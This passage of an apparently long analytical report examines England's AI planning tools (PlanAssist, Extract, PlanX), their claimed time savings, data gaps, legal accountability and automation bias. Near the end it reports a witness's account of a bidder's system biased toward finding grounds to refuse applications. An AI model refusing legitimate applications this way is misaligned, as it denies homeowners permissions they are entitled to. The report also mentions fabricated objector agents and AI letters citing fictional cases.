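The consultation takes at least three of the four weeks. The remaining week includes a weekend, and councils rarely send out letters as soon as an application becomes valid. If an application becomes valid on a Monday and the council notifies the neighbours that Wednesday, comments close on the Wednesday three weeks later. The officer then has the Thursday, the Friday and the following Monday to decide within the four weeks.

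Three working days are enough if the officer has already visited the site, the draft is ready and nobody raises anything new. PlanAssist should help most with these cases, since it can prepare the draft during the consultation. Without a queue, an application for a simple extension could get a decision in four weeks.

| Cause of delay | Can PlanAssist shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Missing documents | Partly. It can find the gap on the first day, but the applicant still has to fill it. |
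| Waiting for an officer | Yes, if officers use the saved time to clear the queue. |
| Public consultation | No. The 21 days are a legal minimum. |
| Site visit | No. The officer still has to travel, though a good summary shows what to look for. |
| Advice from specialists | No. A tree or highways officer has a separate workload. |
| Assessment and drafting | Yes. This is the work to which the 58% applies. |
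| Changes to the design | Very little. The architect needs time to redraw, and neighbours may need another chance to comment. |
| Approval by a senior officer | Unclear. Reports in a standard form are easier to check, but a careful manager may look harder at an AI draft. |

Blake expects the tool's checks on new applications to mean fewer requests for missing information, which seems optimistic because a check made after submission finds the same gaps, only sooner. To reduce requests, the check has to happen before submission. That is one aim of the mandatory data standard for planning applications that MHCLG proposed in November.

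The government's four-week target is also harder to meet than it looks because it applies to "an average case". If that means the arithmetic mean, councils have to offset slow cases with fast ones. No application can legally be decided in less than three weeks, so a fast case can beat the target by at most seven days, while one that takes eight weeks misses it by 28. A council would have to decide four applications in the minimum three weeks to offset each one that takes eight.

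A target for the median wait, which half of homeowners would wait less than and half more, would be much easier to meet. It could be met if more than half of applicants got an answer within four weeks, even if difficult cases took as long as they do now. MHCLG should say which average it means before the larger test produces results.

The 58% figure does not show whether the three councils came close to deciding applications in four weeks. Checking this would require the average number of days from a valid application to a decision in those councils, both before and during the trial. The number of days before validation would also help, because homeowners wait through those too.

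### Were the drafts right?

A tool can save time by doing work well, or by encouraging officers to check less. The 58% could include some of each.

If the five hours in the earlier example include one hour for the site visit and travel, the tool cannot reduce that hour. Reaching a total of 2.1 hours would then mean cutting the desk work from four hours to 1.1, or by more than 70%. The officer would have those 66 minutes to study the drawings, read the comments, check the citations and correct the report. That is realistic for a small extension with no objections, but for the invented two-storey extension in the Conservation Area, it would leave little time to discover that number 18 was a poor comparison.

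Blake's account of the pilots omits how often officers agreed with the drafts, how much they corrected and how many errors they found. These figures matter more than speed. DSIT had asked the competing firms to count how often their prototypes wrongly recommended approval, so the people running the trials already had a suitable measure.

They also had more cases to apply it to than the bidders did. Three average councils decide about 480 applications in four months. At the usual refusal rate of 10%, nearly 50 of those would be refusals, compared with about six in the contest. Fifteen average councils would decide around 7,200 applications in a year, including about 720 refusals. That would be enough to show whether the tool tends to miss particular problems, such as loss of light or harm to a Conservation Area.

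Agreement between officers and drafts would be harder to interpret, because officers see the recommendation before they decide. The picture with GadgetBond's story, apparently a frame from a video, shows an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The real screens may look different, but if they resemble this one, officers see the recommendation before the reasons for it, which makes them more likely to agree and their check less independent. The tool could instead show the evidence first and the recommendation last at no extra cost.

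According to Blake, officers assess every problem that the tool flags. This protects homeowners from false alarms, since an officer can dismiss a warning about a tree that isn't there, but it doesn't catch a tree that the tool has missed. Councils could measure how often the tool misses constraints by having a second officer search a random sample of sites without it.

The wider test is a good opportunity to collect such evidence. If the 12 new councils start at different times, MHCLG can compare those that already have PlanAssist with those still waiting for it, which would separate the tool's effect from seasonal changes and the general fall in applications. The London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) reports that an Assembly committee is investigating AI in planning. The committee could also ask Barnet and Camden for their error figures.

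### Extract after its launch

The most recent figures for Extract's use are those MHCLG gave on 17 June: 50 councils and more than 1,000 documents. i.AI's page in September included no newer total.

That was an average of just over 20 documents per council, compared with about 600 held by a typical council. On i.AI's estimate of about 25 minutes saved per document, the first 1,000 would have saved the 50 councils a little over 400 hours in total, or about eight hours each.

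If councils had processed all 1,000 in the 13 days after the launch and kept up that pace, they would take almost six years to process the roughly 160,000 tree orders missing from the Planning Data Platform. The real pace could be higher now, as more councils join and staff get used to the tool, or lower, because people often try new software on a few documents and then return to their normal work. The number processed also doesn't show how many records officers corrected, finished and published.

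To try to keep councils interested, MHCLG runs online drop-in sessions every two weeks, where staff can see what Extract does and say which documents matter most to them. Councils had already said that section 106 agreements and planning conditions were among the documents that would make the biggest difference, and MHCLG set up a closed pilot for both. It expected the pilot to run over a few weeks and hoped to add both to Extract afterwards, depending on the councils' feedback.

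Councils have good reason to want these. A section 106 agreement might require a developer to pay for school places once the fiftieth home is occupied. The council has to know that the clause exists and notice when that happens, perhaps years after the officer who negotiated it has left. A list of every payment and its trigger would be far more useful than a scanned contract.

Old planning conditions also matter for house extensions. When a council approved an estate in the 1980s, it may have added a condition removing permitted development rights from every house. An owner who doesn't know about the condition could build a conservatory unlawfully, as could one who overlooks an Article 4 Direction. PlanAssist would also give a better assessment if it could find such conditions.

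i.AI's published accuracy figures do not carry over to these documents. Extract's main weakness is placing and tracing maps, whereas section 106 agreements and conditions are mostly text, which it handles better. But legal text has its own difficulties. One clause may depend on a definition 30 pages earlier, and a later agreement may have changed the sum. An officer can see at a glance that a boundary is in the wrong place, but finding a wrong trigger in a contract means reading the contract.

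## The shared planning data that the tools need and produce

PlanAssist checks each application against digital records of the restrictions on the site, so a missing record can make its draft wrong. For example, a council might have made an Article 4 Direction in 1985 for a terrace of railway cottages, removing the owners' right to build rear extensions without applying. If the only copy is in a filing cabinet, the tool won't find the Direction when an owner applies for an extension 4.5 metres deep.

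Owners of terraced houses can normally build three metres out without applying, but here the Direction removed that right. The draft might still say that the owner could build most of the extension anyway, so only the last metre and a half matters. Planners call this a fallback, and where the right exists it can be a good reason to approve a scheme. An officer could check every citation in the draft and find them all correct, because the Direction isn't among them.

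If a search finds nothing, the house may have no Direction, or it may have one that nobody has digitised. Software can distinguish between these cases only if it has data on whether the council's records are complete.

### How much the Planning Data Platform holds

Anyone can use the Planning Data Platform's records for free, either by downloading them or by having software request them automatically. In December 2025 MHCLG reported that the platform held more than 400 datasets from LPAs and had 1.2 million visitors a week. Four months later it reported nearly 7,000 users for all of March, which it said was the highest monthly figure since it had resumed measuring. The 1.2 million were probably mostly automated requests, some from planning software and some from search engines and other bots.

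The *Extract evaluation* still has the most recent coverage figures: 86–88% of Conservation Areas, 18–30% of Article 4 Directions and 16–20% of Tree Preservation Orders. If every council on the platform has published complete sets, as i.AI assumed, about 56 to 70 of the 348 authorities have published their tree orders there. A tool could rely on the platform's tree data in those areas, but elsewhere it would find tree orders only if it could also search the council's own system.

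By the same reasoning, about 300 authorities would have published their Conservation Areas, but in April MHCLG said that "over 100" councils were publishing any data. So another body probably supplied many of the boundaries, most likely Historic England, the government's heritage adviser, which keeps its own national set.

Coverage should improve, because by the end of 2025 MHCLG was funding 122 LPAs to publish data. If all of them published their tree orders in full, the platform would have about 35% of the national total.

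MHCLG relies on grants and persuasion to get these records. The Planning Data (England) Regulations 2026, which took effect on 7 May, make a data standard compulsory for a few facts about local plans. The statutory guidance, *Publish your plan data* (2026), lists these as the timetables for preparing local plans and minerals and waste plans, and the local plan's housing requirement. The guidance does not cover Article 4 Directions or tree orders.

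### How a finished Extract record gets there

A data standard has to define what each field in a record means, as well as set its name and format, because correctly formatted data is still hard to use if the definitions are loose. i.AI found that the meaning of "start date" was ambiguous and that 26% of the platform's records had no start date. End dates were almost always blank, so software might treat an order the council cancelled years ago as still in force.

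After officers download their finished records from Extract, the council puts the file on its website, and the platform collects it from there. The platform links each reference to the council that issued it, because two councils may each have a Conservation Area numbered 12. The August edition of the Open Data Standards Community's *ODSC Session Notes* (2026) describes this arrangement. MHCLG, councils and software companies work together on planning data in this community.

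Publishing the data also spreads any mistakes in it. If an officer doesn't notice that a boundary leaves out the end cottage, every service that uses the platform could give the cottage's owner the wrong answer.

### What PlanX and BOPS do

Councils use PlanX to build online planning services for the public. One of the most popular services tells homeowners whether they need planning permission. They answer questions about the proposed work, and PlanX combines their answers with open data about the site. This takes a few minutes, according to MHCLG's *Transforming planning with PlanX and new funding to help local planning authorities* (2026). Camden closed its duty planner service after introducing this one. People can also apply for permission through PlanX, which prompts them for the information the council needs.

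A missing Direction could do more harm here than in PlanAssist, because no officer checks the answer. The owner of the railway cottage might be wrongly told that no application was needed and start building. That risk is a good reason for a condition MHCLG set in March 2026, when it funded 23 more LPAs to use PlanX for a year. The councils had to have shown commitment to modernising, including by publishing their Conservation Areas, listed buildings, Article 4 Directions and tree orders.

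The new councils would more than double the number of LPAs where PlanX is live. That number fell from 18 at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, and was still 16 in March.

Officers use the Back Office Planning System (BOPS) to consult neighbours, process the application and issue the decision. It receives the applicant's answers from PlanX as data, so nobody has to retype them. By December 2025, four LPAs were running live pilots of BOPS. A third product, the Digital Planning Register, shows the application and the decision to the public.

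### Where the 60% and 45% came from

i.AI's page on the UK government website names no study for its claim that modern planning software cuts invalid applications by 60% and processing time by 45%. Both numbers appear in MHCLG's *Digital Planning Programme* (2024), a review of the year, but there they measure other things.

| Source | Reduction | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| UK government (i.AI's page) | 60% | Invalid applications |
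| UK government (i.AI's page) | 45% | Overall processing time |
| MHCLG, December 2024 | 67% | Inaccuracies in applications, with PlanX |
| MHCLG, December 2024 | 60% | Planning-related calls, with PlanX |
| MHCLG, December 2024 | 45% | Time spent on household assessments, with BOPS |
| MHCLG, December 2024 | 20% | Processing times, with BOPS |
| MHCLG, December 2025 | 40% | Time spent validating and assessing householder applications |

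i.AI probably copied the right numbers and gave them the wrong labels. If so, it more than doubled the saving in processing time, from 20% to 45%.

The BOPS results came from tests with 10 LPAs, but MHCLG doesn't report in its review how many applications the tests covered or how the councils timed them. MHCLG told a reader of its *Digital planning applying digital principles and innovation to transform England's planning system* (2024) that a related figure, a 36% saving, was an average from councils' own tests of PlanX and BOPS against the most commonly used software. The 45% figure may come from the same tests.

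The later 40% figure comes from pilots in Barnet, Camden, Lambeth and Medway, and the design of these pilots is better documented. According to Open Digital Planning's *End-to-end product pilots*, the four councils compared their existing systems with PlanX, BOPS and the Digital Planning Register used together. Open Digital Planning is the network of councils behind the three products. Lambeth and Camden took householder applications from late 2024, while Barnet and Medway began with selected agents.

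That choice could make the results look better, because agents who apply regularly tend to make fewer mistakes than homeowners applying once. Applicants could also still use the old route, so those who chose PlanX may have been more comfortable with online forms. Barnet partly avoided these problems because it put applications through both the new software and its existing system, as MHCLG's *Advancing digital planning* (2025) reports. Its early results were for lawful development certificates, which confirm that work doesn't need permission. Processing one took just over 30 minutes with the new products and an hour longer with the old software. These certificates don't require an officer to weigh a scheme's benefits against its harms, so the result is weak evidence about house extensions.

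In Lambeth, the 40% cut equalled 35 minutes per householder application, which implies that validation and assessment had taken about 88 minutes. Alastair Parvin of Open Systems Lab, the non-profit that develops PlanX, presented it as a cut in "overall processing time". MHCLG's narrower description is more plausible, because applications also go through a 21-day consultation.

If Lambeth's 88 minutes covered all the work that PlanAssist speeds up, a 58% cut would save 51 minutes per case, far less than the 2.9 hours in the earlier five-hour example. The true saving may lie in between, since the 88 minutes may not include writing the report.

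PlanX may do more for homeowners by preventing invalid applications. In Lambeth, 82% of applications made through it were valid on arrival, compared with 33% before, according to the Digital Task Force for Planning's directory. The invalid share therefore fell from 67% to 18%. Local Digital's *Reducing invalid planning applications* puts the average delay from an invalid application at 34 days. If that holds in Lambeth, the change would shorten the average wait by about 17 days. The saving would not show in the council's record for deciding applications on time.

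### A mandatory standard for applications

On 18 November 2026 MHCLG began consulting on England's first mandatory data standard for planning applications. Regulations under the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act would require structured data both when someone applies and when the council decides.

Applicants would probably notice little change, since they would still fill in an online form. The service behind the form, such as Planning Portal, would have to supply their answers in the standard format. The initial standard covers the current forms for the most common types of application.

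Councils would have to process the data in the same format and publish part of it for the Planning Data Platform. The draft that councils tested in the summer had eight published datasets:

- applications, their documents and their sites;
- decision notices and the main dates in each case;
- planning conditions, a record of which decision each belongs to, and section 106 agreements.

The Open Data Standards Community's July notes propose recording an address as a line of text with a postcode and treating the site boundary as the authoritative location. At a minimum, councils would release the matching data they already publish. MHCLG does not intend councils to digitise all their old cases, but it is considering using Extract to fill some of the gaps.

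PlanAssist would benefit mainly from no longer having to interpret the form. It would still have to read the drawings, which show how deep an extension is and where the neighbour's windows are. Past decisions would also be easier to find. In the invented Conservation Area case, the tool could look up the approval at number 18 in a national dataset. But the dataset wouldn't show that number 18 stands at the end of the row, because the reasons for the approval would be in the officer report, which was not in the draft that councils tested.

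Camden is also running a project to get information out of the planning register, the legal record of each application. The PlanAssist trials will test whatever method the project develops.

MHCLG expects a common standard to make planning software cheaper to build and maintain, but its announcement does not estimate what councils and suppliers would spend on the change. The ministry had funded five pilots to test the draft standard with councils, their software suppliers and Planning Portal. MHCLG's *Testing new planning data standards with industry* (2026) reports that all the partners agreed the draft was workable. Their concerns were practical, such as how to record times and addresses, what to do with historic data and how to fit regional requirements into a national standard.

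By August, Leeds, Salford, Redbridge and Dorset had compared their records with the proposed datasets. Basic details of applications and sites matched reasonably well. Decision notices, conditions and section 106 agreements were harder to match, partly because councils often hold this information in PDFs. Councils can close some of the gaps by changing their settings, but other gaps require new software or clearer definitions from MHCLG.

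Dorset's results show why definitions matter. The draft asks for links between related applications, and the council's data produced 58,144 links for 3,576 applications, including 210 for a single application, going back to 1974. Nobody needs all of those, but leaving out relevant links also causes errors. In *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications*, Badii, Datta and Kulka (2026) found that failing to group applications for the same development inflates the count of proposed homes by around 46%. Their University of Warwick team spent three years building a dataset that could correct for this.

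The Planning Data team had planned to start making the standard mandatory in autumn 2025, but in August 2026 MHCLG was still waiting for internal approval to consult. Suppliers told the Open Data Standards Community that they needed a legal deadline to plan their work around. After the consultation closes on 30 December 2026, MHCLG will finalise the regulations and decide how to introduce them. Suppliers will then have to change their products and councils will have to install the new versions, so a national rollout of PlanAssist in 2027 would probably begin before most councils had data in the new format.

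## Who answers for the decision: human review, the law and the London Assembly inquiry

If PlanAssist misses a tree preservation order or relies on a poor precedent, the council is legally responsible for the decision that follows. Google and MHCLG don't grant or refuse permission, and an officer can't excuse a mistake by showing that the software made it. The protection this gives homeowners and their neighbours depends on how closely officers check the drafts.

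### Who can lawfully decide

Local Government Lawyer identifies section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 as the basis for councils' old delegation schemes. The section lets a council delegate decisions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. It doesn't list software, so a council can't delegate a decision to PlanAssist.

Since 31 October, only officers can decide householder applications in most of England. The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor of London, had tried to stop this. Its *Protect Councillor ‘call-in’ powers for local decisions* (2026) reports a motion of 10 September asking the mayor to lobby ministers to scrap the plan. Before the change, when a councillor called in an application for an extension, people who had not worked on the case also went through the report in public. Now everyone who checks a PlanAssist draft before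 the decision works in the planning department.

The officer has to weigh the policies and any other material considerations, including those the tool left out. Courts rarely interfere with how much weight an officer gives each one, but they can quash a permission if the officer ignored something legally relevant or got an important fact wrong. If an officer approved drafts without reading them, a court could also find that the officer had not made a decision at all.

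The officer must also give reasons. Under the 2015 Order that sets the consultation period, a refusal notice must state the full reasons and name the relevant policies. An approval notice needs to give reasons only for its conditions, but separate regulations from 2014 require an officer who grants permission to keep a written record of the reasons and any alternatives considered. For a house extension, the officer report normally serves as this record.

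PlanAssist could improve these records, since busy officers may write very little about a scheme nobody opposes. But the reasons have to be the officer's own. If the officer in the invented Conservation Area case had approved the extension because of its set-back but left in the tool's argument about number 18, the published explanation would rely on a comparison the officer had rejected, even if the decision was sound.

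### When a decision counts as automated

Data protection law has separate rules for decisions that software makes alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote these rules, and the new ones took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

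The rules apply to a "significant decision", meaning one that has a legal effect on a person or affects them to a similar degree. A planning decision probably qualifies when the applicant is an individual, because it changes what they may lawfully build. A council could argue that the decision is about land rather than a person, but the application contains the applicant's name and address, and a refusal stops them from building.

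A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The council must then tell the applicant about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as details about someone's health. If an application for a downstairs bathroom describes the disability of the relative who needs it, software could lawfully decide the case alone only with explicit consent or on limited legal grounds.

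None of this applies if an officer is meaningfully involved. The only factor the Act gives for judging whether involvement is meaningful is how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. This is little help with a planning application for a rear extension. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

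The Act also lets the Secretary of State decide, through regulations approved by Parliament, whether a particular kind of case involves a person meaningfully. The government, which is paying for PlanAssist, could therefore declare that approving a draft counts as meaningful involvement.

That would not make an unread draft safe in planning law, which still requires an officer to decide, even though data protection law now permits many automated decisions if the safeguards are in place.

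### Appeals and court cases

A homeowner whose application is refused normally has 12 weeks to appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. An inspector then decides the application afresh, so the owner doesn't have to prove that the officer or the software made a mistake. In the usual householder procedure, the council relies on its officer report and can't add a fuller statement later. If PlanAssist wrote a weak argument for refusal and the officer left it in, the council has to rely on that argument in the appeal.

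A neighbour who objects to an approval has no right of appeal. The neighbour can ask the High Court for a judicial review, but has only six weeks to file the claim, needs the court's permission to proceed and may face a large legal bill. The judge considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether the extension is a good idea. Even if the officer made a legal error, the court will usually leave the permission in place if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error. It is cheaper to complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who can recommend an apology or a payment but can't overturn the permission.

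Mistaken refusals are therefore much more likely to be discovered than mistaken approvals. At the current approval rate, councils grant about 137,000 householder applications a year and refuse about 15,000. A tool that was slightly too lenient could repeat the same error for years with hardly any of its cases reaching a judge, so MHCLG can't rely on appeals and lawsuits to find out how often the drafts are wrong.

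PlanAssist's log could make a neighbour's case easier to prove. A council defending a judicial review must be open with the court about how it reached its decision, and the draft requirements include a record of when the officer reviewed each assessment. If the log shows that an officer approved a 12-page report 90 seconds after opening it, the council will struggle to argue that the officer considered the objections.

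### What councils have to disclose

The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* sets the clearest disclosure rules in the planning system. According to RICS Land Journal, the chartered surveyors' magazine, the Inspectorate published the guidance in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026. Anyone who deliberately uses AI to draft text, summarise documents or alter images for an appeal must say so, explain what they checked and take responsibility for the material's accuracy. Spellcheckers and other routine tools are exempt. A party whose improper use of AI wastes time may have to pay the other side's costs.

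A council that used PlanAssist would have to declare it in any appeal. It would also have to send the inspector the neighbours' original letters, because the Inspectorate does not accept a summary alone. A summary might omit a point that the inspector has a legal duty to consider.

The guidance includes a sample declaration in which a planning agent states that AI was not used "to formulate professional planning judgements". A council could not easily sign the same statement about a PlanAssist report, because the tool assesses compliance with each policy and recommends a decision. Those are planning judgements even if the officer later agrees with them.

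These rules cover only cases that reach the Inspectorate, which leaves out nearly all approvals. Some councils now set disclosure rules for applicants. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions*, for example, asks them to declare any material use of AI. It would be inconsistent to require this of applicants without also requiring councils to disclose when software has drafted their replies. A sentence in each officer report would be enough, and adding it would take almost no effort.

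The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also requires central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes what the tool does, which data it uses and how people check its output. PlanAssist fits the standard's definition better than Extract, which only prepares data. But the government doesn't require councils to publish these records, and a homeowner couldn't learn from a general description of the tool whether it had drafted the report on their application.

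Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026), researchers at Birkbeck and the civic technology charity mySociety, found a "patchwork" of approaches to AI transparency across London boroughs. Eleven had published a document or strategy, and four had an oversight board. Freedom of Information requests were among the most common ways to find out what a borough was doing with AI.

In October, Camden replied to one such request that its officers had not used PlanAssist on any live application in the borough, according to *AI planning tool had ‘personality’ bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026). The council had given the project team about 100 recently decided householder applications to help develop the tool. It expects to use PlanAssist on live cases in a later phase but has not set a date.

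So in Camden, at least, nobody has yet had to answer for a decision that PlanAssist helped to draft. If the 58% time saving was measured on finished cases, some of it could disappear in live use. An officer who misses an error in a finished case harms nobody, and may check the draft faster than one who has to sign a real decision.

One advantage of finished cases is that the team can compare each draft with the council's decision. As in DSIT's contest, the team would have to stop the tool from finding that decision, because recent decisions are on the public planning register.

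### Why an officer might accept a bad draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It can lead an officer to act on bad advice, such as the comparison with number 18, or to overlook something because the tool omitted it, such as the Article 4 Direction on the railway cottages. The second error is harder to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

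Good drafts can make the problem worse. If one draft in 20 has a serious error, an officer who finishes five householder cases a week will get a faulty draft about once a month, after 19 that were fine. By then the officer has good reason to trust the tool, and careful checking has mostly seemed a waste of time. Officers also test their reasoning by writing it down. Trying to explain an argument that seemed convincing on site can reveal its flaws, and an officer who edits a finished draft may skip that test.

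There is good experimental evidence of the effect in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but still got fewer than half of those scans right. This is worrying for planning because councils often give applications for house extensions to junior officers.

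Evidence from government work is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Both results could hold for planners, who might be swayed by any confident recommendation, whether it came from a person or an algorithm.

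Councils already face that risk when a senior officer signs off a junior colleague's report, but the junior officer has usually visited the site and can answer questions about it. With PlanAssist, the reviewing officer may be the only person who has seen the house.

Automation bias doesn't necessarily make decisions worse overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers working alone overlook a constraint in 3% of cases. If PlanAssist overlooks one in 4% of cases and officers catch half of those, the final error rate is 2%, an improvement even though officers trusted the tool too much. If PlanAssist missed 8% and officers caught only a quarter, the final rate would be 6%, twice that of officers working alone. MHCLG could measure the real rates and should publish them before a national rollout.

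The government and its partners have answered concerns about oversight mainly by pointing to citations, the audit trail and the officer's power to overrule the tool. Citations let an officer check that a policy says what the draft claims, but they can't help the officer spot a policy that the tool missed. The audit trail mostly helps after the decision, when someone complains. The power to overrule is essential in law, but an officer will use it only after noticing a problem. In its June post, MHCLG promised that officers would still evaluate every application "on its own merits" and remain the "key decision maker". Those are the right principles, but they don't show how carefully officers will read the drafts after reviewing many of them.

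A better safeguard would be to test the reviewers as well as the tool. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray queue to keep screeners alert. In training, councils could similarly give officers decided applications, each with an error planted in the draft, and count how many errors they find. Camden's 100 decided cases would be suitable.

### Approving one item at a time

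*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes another AI system for planning departments, which divides the work differently. A pilot began in autumn 2025 at four UK planning authorities. Councils must publish application documents but protect the personal information in them, so staff spend a lot of time blacking out phone numbers and signatures. The system finds these details, fills in basic facts such as a document's title and date, and checks site plans for things like a north arrow. Barber works for Arcus Global, whose planning software contains the system.

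The system can't finalise any action without an officer's explicit approval. It lists each name or phone number it finds, and the officer confirms which ones to remove. It records every step in a log that nobody can alter. Malmqvist and Barber call this approach "AI-in-the-Loop", meaning that a person does the task with help from AI. They contrast it with "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which the AI does the task and passes only difficult cases to a person.

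PlanAssist falls somewhere between the two. An officer has to approve every case, but the tool makes the first assessment of the whole application and the officer reviews it. Approving a report also covers much more than approving a redaction. An officer can check in a second whether a string of digits is a phone number, but a single approval of a report may cover 30 factual claims and several judgements.

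Before the pilot, Malmqvist and Barber tested the system on 440 documents from two authorities. The median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92% of the suggestions. As with PlanAssist's override rate, a high acceptance rate could reflect good suggestions or careless users. Some caution seems to have been necessary, because the system found 97% of names but only 92% of signatures, missing about one in 12. Item-by-item approval doesn't catch these omissions, because an officer who works only from the list of suggestions won't see a signature that isn't on it.

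PlanAssist could borrow two features. Officers could approve each finding separately, starting with the measurements and then moving to the judgements. This would take longer but make it harder to accept a weak argument along with several correct facts. The Arcus system also uses simple fixed rules to check some of the AI's work, such as whether the scale the AI read on a plan is one the council accepts. PlanAssist could check an extension's width against a policy limit in the same way. Neither feature would help much with questions of character, which have no rule to check against.

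### The London Assembly inquiry

The London Assembly's Planning and Regeneration Committee began taking evidence on AI in October. The inquiry's broad question is the title of the Assembly's *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026). The committee can publish recommendations, but it has no power over the PlanAssist contract or the boroughs' planning decisions.

Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, attracted the most attention of any witness. Osley reports that Kiely had advised an unnamed "California-based company" bidding for the government's planning contract. Its system had processed three or four applications, using data he thought came from Islington and Camden. Kiely said that when he led a team, he could tell which officer had written a report. He said this system also had a "personality", in that it looked for a problem and then used it as grounds to refuse.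 When he raised this, the company told him the system would learn.

Kiely did not say the system was PlanAssist. Thirty-five suppliers responded to the first stage of the competition, and bidders could work with partners, so his description doesn't identify a company. Three or four cases are also too few to show how often the system would have recommended refusal. But an experienced planner can learn a lot from the reasoning in a report, and the fault he described is also a legal one. Breaking one policy isn't enough to justify a refusal, because the officer has to consider the plan as a whole and anything else relevant.

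The competition may have encouraged this behaviour. DSIT treated false approvals as critical errors, and assessors gave credit for spotting things the original officer had missed, so companies had good reason to build systems that looked for problems. The wider PlanAssist trial should therefore count wrongly recommended refusals as well as wrongly recommended approvals.

Other witnesses worried about who would benefit from AI. Lauren Andres, a professor at University College London's planning school, warned that it could favour people with better AI skills who can "influence the algorithm". Chris de Gruben of the consultancy Artefact said his company had built virtual planning committees for every local authority, which let a developer test a scheme against the known interests of individual councillors. These could help a developer with a large housing scheme, but not with house extensions,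 because officers now decide all of those.

Benali Hamdache, a Green Assembly Member and Islington councillor, raised the risk of using AI on sensitive data, such as a council's search for Gypsy, Roma and Traveller sites. By his account, Islington's planners want to put the money from higher fees into "technology rather than people". That is a reasonable choice if the technology works, but a department short of officers will find it harder to review the drafts properly.

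The committee planned a second session in late November with Theo Blackwell, City Hall's chief digital officer, and planners from Barnet, Lambeth, Ealing and Greenwich. Barnet has tested PlanAssist, and Lambeth is due to join the trial. On 25 November the London Assembly announced that the investigation would continue.

### Objections that AI writes and AI reads

Much of the October hearing was about the public's use of AI. Nissa Shahid, who leads digital work in town planning at the engineering firm Arup, said residents used to share template letters but now use AI. A person can buy a generated response for £99. Kiely had asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to object to a house at the end of a garden, and each produced four or five pages that he said sounded good but were "complete rubbish".

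Councils have complained about the same thing. The Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* says that some AI-written comments are too long and cite policies or court cases that don't exist. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, by longwall, points out that officers still have to read and record these comments even when they raise no valid planning point. A resident can produce a five-page comment in a minute, and an officer may need an hour to discover that a court case it cites is fictional.

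A large number of objections shouldn't change the decision, because officers consider the points raised and not how many people raise them, so eighty letters about parking count as one issue. But reading them all takes time, and an officer might miss the one letter from a neighbour whose kitchen really would lose light.

In a trial, an AI tool for analysing responses to local plans cut the time needed from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Five more planning authorities, including Greenwich, have since tested it. PlanAssist does a similar job for individual applications. Kiely told objectors that sending a pile of material was pointless because the council would put it into a machine and get "ten bullet points" back, and he warned of a "battle of the AI bots".

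Andrew Boff, an independent Assembly Member, doubted that this was new. Councils have always dealt with petitions, and he asked whether objecting to AI letters was like complaining about the weather. Kiely replied that it all costs money. Boff has a point, since AI also helps people who write poor English or can't afford a planning consultant, and the Planning Inspectorate explicitly allows them to use it for drafting and translation.

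The Local Government Association asks AI companies to make their chatbots use only verifiable sources and relate comments to the English system. That could work well if the largest companies cooperate, because most people use one of a few chatbots. Services that charge for objections have less reason to shorten them. longwall suggests that the Inspectorate's declarations of AI use might be part of the answer, but those declarations have some force in appeals because of the threat of paying costs. An ordinary objector to a house extension faces no such risk, and a council couldn't safely ignore a valid point just because its author hadn't declared using AI.

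Fake objectors would be a more serious problem. De Gruben told the committee that he could build agents that invent people and submit comments in their names, and that this would "100 per cent happen". Councils can defend against this more easily than against long letters. For example, a claim about lost light depends on where the objector lives, so an officer or PlanAssist could check the address.

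### Dependence on one supplier

Google supplies the AI models behind both Extract and PlanAssist. If Google raised its prices, withdrew a model or had a long outage, it could affect every council that used the tools. MHCLG's main protections are its ownership of the new software and the draft requirement for a tool that can switch to another company's model.

Switching would keep the service running, but the new model might judge cases differently. If each system has a personality, as Kiely described, a council could suddenly become stricter about side extensions without changing any policy. MHCLG would need to test the replacement on a large set of past cases before councils relied on it. The ministry will own the training data made from planning decisions, which should make that test easier to build.

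Councils also can't leave bias checks to the supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer's wish to keep its data confidential did not excuse the force. The same equality duty applies to councils, which would need evidence that PlanAssist treats, for example, extensions for disabled residents fairly. MHCLG could gather that evidence once and share it with all councils.

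The timing of the contract is a weaker point. The government now plans to expand PlanAssist to 15 councils and offer it to every council in England by the end of 2027, according to Osley. The contract is due to end less than five months later, on 17 May 2028, though it can be extended for a year. MHCLG would then have to negotiate a new deal just as hundreds of planning departments were getting used to the tool. MHCLG will be in a stronger position if it has already shown that PlanAssist works with a competitor's model.
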